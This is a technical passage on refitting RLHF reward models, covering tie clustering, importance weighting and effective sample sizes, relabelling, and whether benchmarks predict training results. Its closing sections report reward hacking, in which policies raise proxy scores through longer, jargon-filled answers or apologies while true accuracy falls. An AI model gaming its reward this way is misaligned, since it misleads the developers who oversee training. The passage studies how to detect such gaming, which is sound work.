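Labellers declare ties at very different rates. In an experiment on expert aesthetic judgements, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found tie rates from 0 to 25.7 percent, and the annotators who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus.

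Viswanathan and colleagues instead merge close scores during policy training. They run the reward model four times on each response with a small part of the network randomly switched off, and use the variation to estimate the score's uncertainty. Responses whose scores probably differ by less than a chosen amount go into one cluster, and each cluster gets a whole-number reward based on its rank. Under GRPO, if a group's responses all fall into one cluster, their advantages are zero and only the KL penalty contributes to the update.

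For the reward model GRM, clustering raised the share of equally good pairs treated as equal from 41 to 79 percent but lowered the share of unequal pairs ranked correctly from 97 to 83 percent. Both changes were smaller for Skywork V1, from 42 to 53 percent and from 99 to 97 percent.

Clustering reduced hedging in the controlled experiment. Viswanathan and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with four existing reward models. Clustering did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and they report no significant losses in the others. Some comparisons are very noisy, though. With Skywork V2 and a strong KL penalty, average accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 51.6 to 33.4 percent, but the standard deviation was 28.3 points because one run failed completely.

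| Remedy | Effect on near ties | Main risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting by score gap | More influence on the fit | Amplifies label noise and overlooks pairs that the proxy separates wrongly | Derivation; Related results favor confident pairs |
| Margins | Larger score differences | Can separate true ties | Small accuracy gains in Qin and colleagues |
| Top-weighted ranking losses | More influence near the top, but close pairs still count little | Needs graded labels | Derivation for near ties |
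| Labelling hard pairs | More information about small gaps | Cost of new labels | Derivation |
| Repeated labels | Shows whether preferences are split | Very high cost for each pair | Exact variance formula |
| Treating close scores as ties | Little or no update from small differences | Hides some real differences | Policy-training gains in Viswanathan and colleagues, with noisy results |

The evidence for treating close scores as ties is most direct for policy training with normalized advantages. Developers can combine this method with any target distribution because it changes how the policy uses the scores, not how the reward model learns them. But they have to set the width of a tie for each reward model. Viswanathan and colleagues used 13 handwritten prompts to choose widths of 10 points for Skywork V1 and 0.08 for ArmoRM. As the policy's responses become more alike, more of them will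 count as ties under a fixed width, including some that differ in quality, so developers should check the width again whenever they refit the reward model.

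## How much usable data each target leaves

All of these targets use the same labelled comparisons, but the further a target is from the starting policy, the smaller the effective sample size. Developers can calculate this reduction before refitting the reward model, and sometimes it is large enough to rule out a target.

### Effective sample sizes in the running example

Let M be the average squared weight of a response drawn from the starting policy. The weights average 1, so the weights of N responses add up to about N, and their squares add up to about N × M. That gives an effective sample size of about N/M. If developers weight each pair by the product of its two responses' weights, N pairs have an effective sample size of about N/M².

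With a perfect reward model, M has a simple form for each target:

- A tilt of strength s gives a response with gold reward x the weight exp(sx − s²/2). Averaging its square over a standard normal x gives M = exp(s²).
- Best-of-n gives the weight n·uⁿ⁻¹, where the quantile u is uniform between 0 and 1, so M = n²/(2n − 1).
- A cutoff that keeps only the top share d gives those responses the weight 1/d, so M = 1/d.

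Developers can also reweight only one response in each pair, which targets comparisons between a response from the target distribution and one from the starting policy. Either response can take either role, so the best weight is the average of the two responses' weights. The mean square of this weight is (M + 1)/2, which is much smaller than M² when M is large.

The table gives the results for 100,000 pairs.

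| Target | KL divergence per response | M | Effective pairs, both responses reweighted | Effective pairs, one response reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt of strength 1 | 0.5 nats | 2.7 | 13,500 | 53,800 |
| Tilt of strength 2 | 2 nats | 54.6 | 34 | 3,600 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.64 nats | 2.3 | 19,100 | 60,900 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 nats | 8.3 | 1,470 | 21,600 |
| Top 1 percent | 4.6 nats | 100 | 10 | 2,000 |

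Best-of-16 leaves more than 40 times as many effective pairs as the tilt of strength 2, although their KL divergences are similar. If the tilt is adjusted to match best-of-16's KL divergence of 1.84 nats, best-of-16 still leaves about 23 times as many. It leaves more because its weights are capped, unlike the tilt's. At strength 2, half of the tilt's M comes from responses with gold rewards above 4, which make up one response in 32,000.

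The targets designed for selection are better justified for that purpose and leave even more usable data. A target of best-of-16 winners paired with draws they beat leaves about 23,400 effective pairs, and a target of winners paired with their runners-up leaves about 3,000.

An effective sample size computed from real weights can be too high because the data may lack the rare pairs that matter most. Under the tilt of strength 2, the figure of 34 depends on pairs whose two gold rewards add up to about 8 or more, and only one pair in 130 million reaches that sum. A typical set of 100,000 pairs contains none of them, so the effective sample size computed from its weights would be a few hundred, about ten times too high.

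### Why real policies leave less

The table assumes that the policy changes only in ways that raise its reward. Real policies also change their wording, length and format, and every change makes the weights more uneven.

The upper limit on usable data shrinks exponentially with K, the KL divergence of the target from the starting policy. M, the average squared weight over the starting policy's responses, equals the average weight over the target's responses. That average is at least the exponential of the average log-weight, and the average log-weight is K. So M is at least exp(K), and N pairs are worth at most N·exp(−2K). (The logarithm of M is the Rényi divergence of order 2.) For 100,000 pairs, the limit falls to a single pair at 5.8 nats per response. Ackermann and colleagues plot their policies over tens of nats. At such distances, raw weights would leave almost no usable data, whatever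 the shape of the target.

Changes unrelated to quality can cause most of this loss. If the policy in the running example tilts toward quality with strength 1 and also shifts ten stylistic habits by half a standard deviation each, the habits add only 1.25 nats of KL divergence per response, but they reduce the number of effective pairs from 13,500 to 91.

*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for classifiers. The method learns a small set of features that predict the label, estimates the probability ratio for those features alone, and fits a weighted predictor on them. Examples with the same features share one weight, so irrelevant variation averages out. In the example above, weights based only on quality would restore the 13,500 pairs. Across six synthetic and real datasets, the full method had the highest average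 accuracy of four variants.

Applying this to reward models requires features that contain everything in the response that affects the label, and a final predictor that uses nothing else. A reward model that takes the whole text as input can still respond to length. If the weights ignore length, the refit no longer targets the current policy's long answers, and a length bias may remain. Jiao and colleagues did not test reward models.

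### Nearer targets and mixtures

When the chosen target leaves too little data, the simplest fix is to choose one closer to the distribution the data came from. With both responses in each pair reweighted, reducing the tilt strength from about 1.5 to 1.07 raises the effective sample size from 1,000 to 10,000, out of 100,000 pairs.

Developers can also temper the measured weights with an exponent η below 1. If the logarithms of the pair weights are roughly normal with variance v, the share of the data that remains usable is exp(−η²v). For a policy 20 nats from the starting policy, v = 80, so an exponent of 0.17 leaves 10 percent. An exponent of 0.03, the largest in Ackermann and colleagues' sweep, leaves 93 percent. Noise from uneven weights therefore probably doesn't explain the sweep's flat results, unless the real weights have much heavier tails than the formula assumes. Ackermann and colleagues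 also shrank their dataset and still beat PPO, but their weights were nearly equal, so the test doesn't show how well uneven weights work on a small dataset.

Reweighting only one response in each pair keeps far more data, but it changes what the reward model learns. The refitted model mainly learns to distinguish the target's responses from ordinary ones, while a policy-gradient step depends on differences among the current policy's own responses. The mixed pairs still provide useful evidence about bad responses. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, a third of the mixed pairs would contain the harmful response C, and refitting would keep the safer reward model, M.

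The target can also be a mixture of several policies. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta, where they wanted to choose among new ad-ranking policies using only records from the old one. They trained a reward model to predict clicks and used it to estimate each new policy's click rate. They also trained a classifier to guess which policy had chosen each ad, and converted its probabilities into ratios for weighting the records. One version of the reward model targeted an equal mixture of all the candidate policies, while another approach trained a separate reward model for each candidate.

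In simulations where the effective sample size was below 40 percent of the data, the mixture version picked the best policy in 81 percent of trials, compared with 75 percent for separate reward models and 67 percent for an unweighted one. The mixture also beat the separate models when the policies overlapped more. On production traffic with five candidates, the success rates were 40 percent for the mixture, 36 percent for the unweighted model, 24 percent for separate models and 20 percent for random choice. These candidates were almost tied, so the production result is weak evidence. The study used the reward models only to compare finished policies. Training a policy against them would have made their errors matter more.

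The mixture is stable because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so a mixture's M is at most the average M of its parts. In the running example, an equal mixture of tilts with strengths 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 leaves about 610 effective pairs, compared with 34 for the strongest tilt alone. Nearly all of the gain comes from the weaker tilts, though, and there is still as little evidence about the strongest one as before. A mixture is most useful when developers don't know how far training will go, or want to keep the evidence that stops a refit from forgetting old mistakes.

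Malmir and colleagues also found a case where a high effective sample size was a bad sign. When they hid all the ad features from the classifier, it could no longer distinguish the policies, so every weight became equal. The effective sample size rose from 59 to 100 percent of the data, but the weights no longer corrected anything.

### New labels or old ones

New comparisons of responses sampled from the target need no weights. By the measure used here, 34 of them provide as much usable data as 100,000 old pairs reweighted toward the tilt of strength 2. Reweighting is therefore most useful for targets close to the starting policy, where much of the old data remains usable.

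Large developers adopted relabelling early. In 2022, Anthropic researchers led by Yuntao Bai described updating their preference models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. Meta reported in 2023 that it collected new comparisons from its latest Llama 2 chat model before each round of tuning, to keep the reward model accurate on that model's responses. Neither report compared relabelling with reweighting, which Ackermann and colleagues say they were the first to try for this problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes repeatedly updating preference data and reward models as normal in production systems.

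Newer work focuses on getting more from each label. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) points out that the usual procedure wastes labels because it relies on the policy's randomness to produce informative responses. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested a more active approach at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter language model and used a larger reward model to simulate human choices. The standard method collected all its comparisons from the starting policy. Their method updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, and chose pairs to reduce the reward model's uncertainty.

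With fewer than 20,000 labels, the new method matched the standard one with 200,000. Only part of this tenfold gain can come from labelling the current policy's responses, because the method also changed which pairs to label and how the policy learned. Frequent updating also made earlier online methods collapse after some number of batches, which Asghari and colleagues prevented by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal.

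Developers can pool old labeled pairs with new ones sampled from the target. If the new pairs make up a share λ of the pool, the pool's density is at least λ times the target's density everywhere, so no weight can exceed 1/λ. The effective sample size is then at least the number of new pairs. Computing the weights requires the probability of every response under each policy that contributed data, a requirement that Ackermann and colleagues name as a limitation of their method.

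Unlabelled responses are a cheaper substitute for labelled ones. DIAL, Wu and Choudhury's method for aligning a reward model's internal representations, has been tested on fixed domains and during PPO training. In the PPO test, it kept adapting the reward model to the current policy's responses, and the policy reached a higher true reward sooner. DIAL avoids uneven weights, but it provides no new evidence about which of those responses are better.

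### Whether large networks respond to weights

Even a well-supported target may have little effect on a large network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to separate cats from dogs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected the classifiers early in training, but after many passes through the data, most of the weights they tried gave results indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. The same happened when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases.

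The Bradley-Terry loss has the property that causes this. When a reward model gives the preferred response a lead of m points, the loss is about exp(−m) for large m. Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w · exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w)),

so a weight of 16 has the same effect as shortening the lead by 2.8 points. That matters when leads are around 3 points and hardly at all when they are around 100. If a network can rank every training pair correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by stretching its scores, and the weights lose their influence.

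Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a version of this for linear models. If the model can separate the data perfectly, the weights change only how fast training approaches its final direction. Otherwise, the weights help determine the solution on the part of the data it can't separate. Human comparisons contain contradictions and mistakes, which makes the second case more likely. In the running example, about 27 percent of the labels favor the worse response, so a reward model that learned only true quality would fit about 73 percent of them. But a large network can memorize individual mistakes, and then the first case applies.

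In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue that importance weights stop having an effect because of the exponential tail of the standard loss, not the size of the network. When they used a loss whose tail shrinks as a power of the margin, the weights kept their effect even after the model fitted every example. On image datasets, the new loss beat the weighted standard loss by up to 9 percent in test accuracy. Based on their theory for linear models with unequal class sizes, they recommend cubing the ordinary weight. Tempering uses an exponent below 1, so the right exponent may depend on whether the network has separated its data. With the new loss, a reward model's score differences would no longer translate directly into Bradley-Terry probabilities.

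Penalizing large parameters is a more familiar remedy. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the weights' effect, as did batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals, but dropout did not. They were uneasy about the result because the strength of the correction then depends on an unrelated setting. Stopping training early also preserves the weights' effect, and reward models often train for only one or a few passes through the data.

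Direct evidence on reward models is limited. Malmir and colleagues' weights improved a small click model with one hidden layer of 64 units, and clicks are too noisy for such a network to separate. Ackermann and colleagues' full-strength weights worked in a model with four hidden units, but the weights in their language-model experiments were too nearly equal to show whether strong weights work in large models. None of these experiments applied strong weights to a large preference model that had nearly memorized its comparisons. Developers can check for memorization by comparing how often the reward model agrees with its training labels and how often repeat labellers agree with each other. If the model's rate is much higher, it is memorizing the labels, and the weights are probably losing their effect.

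### A worked decision

Suppose developers have 100,000 comparisons and a current policy that is 20 nats from the starting policy and has an average proxy score two standard deviations higher. The logarithms of the pairs' weights have a variance of about 80.

The developers first need to know how much data is enough. Fannjiang and Listgarten suggest tracking the effective sample size and skipping the refit when that size is too small for the model's capacity, but they give no threshold. The developers can find one by training reward models on random, unweighted subsets of different sizes. Suppose held-out accuracy drops noticeably with fewer than 10,000 pairs.

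| Target | Setting that leaves 10,000 effective pairs | Average score reached, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy, raw weights | None | 2 |
| Current policy, tempered weights | Exponent 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Tilt by proxy score, both responses | Strength 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Tilt by proxy score, one response | Strength 1.7 | 1.7 for that response |
| New labels on the current policy's pairs | 10,000 new comparisons | 2 |

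Tempering uses up most of the data on changes in wording unrelated to the score, so it covers only 17 percent of the distance. The tilt excludes those changes and covers more than half.

If the developers cannot buy labels, the tilt of strength 1.07 on both responses is the best choice for policy-gradient training, and the stronger one-response tilt suits selection. These settings assume normally distributed scores, so the developers should recompute the effective sample size from the actual weights. They should also compute it for groups of prompts, because a few prompts may account for most of the total weight. If the recomputed effective sample size is below 10,000, they can lower the strength until it reaches that level.

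A team with money for 10,000 new comparisons should label pairs sampled from the current policy instead. It can then pool the old pairs with the new ones using the combined weights, though at 20 nats the old pairs will add almost nothing.

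## Testing whether the chosen target was the right one

Refitting the reward model with new weights may not make it more accurate on the target distribution, or it may improve accuracy there without producing a better policy. Developers can test for the first failure with fresh samples from each candidate target. Testing for the second takes full training runs, because benchmark scores don't reliably predict the results of training.

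### Measuring accuracy on fresh samples

Held-out comparisons from the original dataset use the starting policy's responses, so they favor the unweighted reward model. Razin and colleagues argue for measuring accuracy on the prompts used in policy training and on the current policy's responses. *EvoRS* (2026) adds that a useful reward has to separate responses to the same prompt.

Developers can fit one reward model for each candidate target, plus an unweighted one, and test them all on fresh pairs from several distributions: the starting policy, the current policy, the policy at the end of the round, and best-of-n winners paired with a response they beat. A reward model weighted toward the current policy should beat the unweighted one on the current policy's pairs. If it doesn't, the weights left too little effective data or had little effect on the network, and developers can drop that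 target without training a policy.

Only pairs that differ in quality are informative. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* describes a run in which 57 percent of the training groups had eight correct answers or eight wrong ones, so the reward provided almost no training signal in those groups.

This test needs few labels because only the pairs that two reward models rank differently affect the difference between their accuracies. Suppose the models disagree on 100 of 1,000 pairs, and one is right on 60 of these and the other on 40. The difference in accuracy is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1 point, and estimating it requires only 100 labels.

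Noisy labels shrink the measured difference. If labellers pick the better response in a share p of the disputed pairs, the measured difference is 2p − 1 times the true one. At p = 0.6, a true difference of 2 points is measured as 0.4 points, and detecting it takes 25 times as many pairs as with perfect labels.

The right measure depends on how developers will use the reward model:

- **Policy-gradient training:** the share of current-policy pairs that the reward model and the gold reward rank the same way. Ackermann and colleagues tracked this in their two-dimensional demonstration. The variance of the scores belongs beside it, since an accurate reward model with bunched scores can teach slowly.
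- **Late training, when responses are alike:** the same accuracy, calculated separately for small and large gaps in gold reward.
- **Best-of-n:** the gold reward of the selected response as n grows, on a fixed pool of responses.
- **The final policy:** the gold reward it reaches at a given KL divergence from the starting policy.

Splitting accuracy by gap size matters when developers compare two stages of training, because overall accuracy falls as responses become more alike, even if the reward model stays the same.

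For best-of-n, one labelled pool gives the whole curve. Rank a prompt's K responses by proxy score, from 1 for the lowest to K for the highest. The response at rank j wins a random draw of n with probability

C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the gold rewards with these weights gives the result for every n up to K. With a pool of 32, the top response gets half the weight at n = 16 and all of it at n = 32, so the end of the curve depends on one response per prompt and is noisy. Gui and colleagues warn against extending a rising curve beyond the size of the pool. Best-of-32 is also only 2.5 nats from the starting policy, while the policies that Ackermann and colleagues trained moved tens of nats.

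For the final policy, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, use a ratio:

One way to test the chosen target is to divide the gain in gold reward from training on the proxy by the gain from training on the gold reward itself. Both gains are measured from the gold reward at the start of training.

Both runs use the same settings. A ratio of 1 means that the proxy's errors did not make the trained policy worse. The ratio can exceed 1 because a proxy sometimes trains a policy faster than the gold reward does.

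### An experiment that isolates the target

A fair test uses the same comparisons and optimizer for every reward model and varies only the weights on the comparisons. It also controls for the other things that change when a new round begins.

| Arm | Reward model after the first round | KL reference | Value function and optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | First one, unchanged | Starting policy | Kept |
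| Reset | First one, unchanged | Starting policy | Reset |
| Moved reference | First one, unchanged | Current policy | Reset |
| Unweighted refit | New fit, with every weight equal to 1 | Current policy | Reset |
| Shuffled weights | New fit, with one target's weights assigned to random pairs | Current policy | Reset |
| Weighted refit, one arm per target | New fit, with that target's weights | Current policy | Reset |
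| Fresh labels | New fit on newly labelled pairs from the current policy | Current policy | Reset |

The effect of the target is the difference between the results of the weighted refit and the unweighted one. The unweighted refit should start from a new random seed, so that both refits get any benefit of optimizing against several reward models in turn. Ackermann and colleagues' experiments lack this control.

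Shuffling the weights across examples keeps them just as uneven but removes their connection to the target. If a refit with the real weights beats one with shuffled weights but loses to an unweighted one, the target is probably sensible, but weighting toward it leaves too little effective data. The results from the arm with fresh labels give an estimate of how much a good correction could gain.

When comparing targets, developers should rescale each set of weights to average 1, so that no arm trains with larger steps than another. They should also adjust the targets to give the same effective sample size, or they will be comparing amounts of data as well as targets. Moving the KL reference weakens the penalty, so they should train each arm at several penalty strengths and plot gold reward against KL divergence from the starting policy.

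The number of seeds matters most. Ackermann and colleagues' two-round method had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across three seeds. With a standard deviation of 3 points and three seeds per arm, the difference between two arms has a standard error of

√(3²/3 + 3²/3) ≈ 2.4 points,

and a 95 percent interval reaches about 6.8 points in each direction. The refit in their method added at most 4.2 points. To detect a difference of that size four times out of five takes about nine seeds per arm, and a difference of 2 points takes about 36.

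Developers can reduce the noise by giving every arm the same starting policy and preference comparisons for a given seed, then comparing arms within seeds. Each of Ackermann and colleagues' seeds had its own starting policy and comparisons, and the starting policies' win rates alone had a standard deviation of 4.5 points. If half of the variance is common to the arms, pairing them lowers the standard error of the difference between two arms from 1.4 points to 1.0 with nine seeds.

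Testing many targets also produces false winners. If four targets are equally good and each is run with three seeds, the highest score will exceed the lowest by 3.6 points on average. With one run each, the typical gap is about 6 points, which is more than the 4.3 points between the best and worst exponents in Ackermann and colleagues' sweep. Developers should therefore choose the main comparison before they see any results.

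This experiment is feasible for small models. At the speed Ackermann and colleagues report, running an unweighted refit and three targets with nine seeds each would take about 16 days on eight GPUs.

### How well offline scores predict training results

Developers would prefer to skip these runs and choose a reward model by its benchmark score. Several studies have measured how well that works.

| Study | Reward models | How the reward models were used | Offline score | Correlation with the result |
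|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Choosing training pairs for DPO | Accuracy on human preferences | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | RewardBench 2 | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | RewardBench 2 | 0.72, or −0.72 without three deliberately bad models |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | Accuracy on RewardBench | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Accuracy on RewardBench | 0.61 |
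| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Policy gradient on four language models | Accuracy on the training prompts | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |

The studies use different kinds of correlation, so small differences between rows mean little. But the benchmarks clearly predict best-of-n better than reinforcement learning.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built the PPE benchmark in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* and tested it against human votes. They had nine reward models score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, then used each model's scores to choose pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preferred and rejected responses without scoring new ones. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies.

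The correlation of 0.77 is uncertain because it comes from only nine reward models. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and Frick and colleagues compared many metrics on the same nine models. The policies also performed similarly, since the ratings imply that the best would beat the worst in about 56 percent of votes. Accuracy on an older benchmark, RewardBench, correlated negatively with the votes. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that the policies had little chance to exploit the reward models, because DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs.

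*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct response out of four. Benchmark scores predicted best-of-16 results well. The paper also reports PPO runs with 17 reward models, and its published scores give a correlation of 0.72 between benchmark scores and PPO results. That correlation depends on three reward models trained on reversed preferences. Among the other 14, the correlation is −0.72 for PPO and 0.65 for best-of-16.

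The reversal comes from a mismatch between some reward models and the policy. Nine reward models shared the policy's lineage and training prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 50 to 69, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, up from 54.1 before training. The other five were either built from a different language model or trained on different prompts. Their benchmark scores were 66 to 73, but they produced policies scoring only 54.5 to 58.5. Benchmark scores can therefore be used to identify a broken reward model, but not to choose between two decent ones. Refits of the same reward model with different weights will usually differ less than these models did.

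Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each one in turn as the gold reward for the others. A reward model's accuracy best predicted the outcome of PPO when it was measured on pairs of a high-ranking and a middling response, and the outcome of best-of-n when it was measured on pairs of a middling and a poor response. The researchers think accuracy in the high-reward region matters more for PPO because PPO moves further into that region.

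This is the closest evidence on which responses should get more weight in training, and it favors comparing top responses with ordinary ones over comparing top responses with each other. But the reward models differed only in how many labels were flipped, whereas reweighting produces systematic differences. Drawing the test responses from the policy's own model made little difference. The correlation with PPO was 0.65 for those responses and 0.53 to 0.60 for responses from three other models, and for best-of-n the policy's own responses did worst. But those responses came from the model before training, so they don't show whether it helps to update the target as the policy changes.

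A reward model's calibration, meaning how closely its predicted probabilities match how often it is right, was an even weaker guide. Wen and colleagues found that it had a correlation of 0.17 with the best-of-n result and 0.06 with the PPO result. A refit that only improves calibration on the current policy's pairs may therefore have little effect on either result.

Newer studies mostly agree that a more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), language models that reasoned before judging were more accurate than ones that answered directly at every size tested, but the order often reversed once a policy was trained against them. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to better chatbot results, and how easily the reward model could be hacked mattered more.

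*PRMB* (2026) gives a more favorable result for best-of-n in counselling conversations, where RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.63 with the outcome and a specialized benchmark had 0.70. However, the outcome was similarity in wording to a counsellor's reply, which is a crude measure of quality.

*R-Align* (2026) reports the highest correlations with training results, 0.92 to 0.96 on three benchmarks. Its score measures whether a reward model's stated reasons are sound as well as whether its labels are correct. Label accuracy alone was a weak predictor of those results. The method requires a reward model that explains its choices, so it can't be used with one that only returns a number.

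A correlation between accuracy and policy quality can also come from a third factor, such as model size. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a weak positive correlation for one training method, but it disappeared among models of the same size, because larger models were better at both.

### Signs that a target has failed

When a few pairs have most of the total weight, the effective sample size is small, and refits on different random halves of the data rank the same responses differently. Developers can also remove the 1 percent of pairs with the largest weights and refit. If the rankings change a lot, the fit depended on those pairs. They can also check the average raw weight, which should be close to 1. For 100,000 pairs and a policy 20 nats from the starting policy, it will typically be a few millionths, because the data contain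 none of the pairs that make up most of the target distribution.

The target may have been wrong if the weighted reward model is more accurate than the unweighted one on the current policy's pairs but less accurate on pairs from the end of the round. The earlier example with responses A, B and C failed in this way. A test set that pairs current responses with old ones can reveal the problem before training resumes.

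If the weighted and unweighted refits perform equally well and both beat the arm that keeps the first reward model, the gain comes from having a second reward model rather than from the weighting. Equal weights are then the better choice because they use all the data.

**The proxy reward rises while the gold reward stays flat or falls.** *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a severe case in legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 percent. By the end, accuracy on a set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously missed. Its answers were 86 words longer and had more citations and legal jargon. The correlation between proxy and gold reward across recent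 samples stayed near zero during training, so plotting it as training ran would have exposed the problem early.

### Checks without a gold reward

Most developers have no gold reward, only human judgements. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that training and evaluation then both rely on human approval, so their failures are correlated. If labellers like confident answers, the reward model learns to score them highly, and the same labellers will approve of a policy that exploits this preference. Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't help if that judge also labelled the training data. The evaluation needs a different source, such as experts with more time or questions with known answers.

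The checks on the weights and the comparison of reward models refit on random halves of the data need no gold reward. Growing disagreement between the two refit models on new responses suggests that the policy has left the region the data cover. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both models can learn the same preference for length.

Developers can detect such a preference by plotting simple statistics of the responses, such as length, formatting and the frequency of stock phrases, against the proxy reward. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its score largely by writing longer answers, while response length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model. Huang and colleagues describe a run that collapsed because the reward model gave high scores to apologies. Counting the apologies would have revealed the problem.

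They also found that the policy's internal activations differ between responses that exploit the reward model and normal ones. This difference could be used to detect exploitation automatically, but someone has to identify examples of exploitation first, and the activations for the same response change as the policy trains.

Blind human comparisons of the final policies remain the most direct test. If one policy truly wins 55 percent of the time, it takes about 780 votes to detect the difference four times out of five. That is few enough to compare the best weighted refit with the unweighted one. The result applies only to the two policies compared, and another training run with the same weights could reverse it, so several seeds are still needed.
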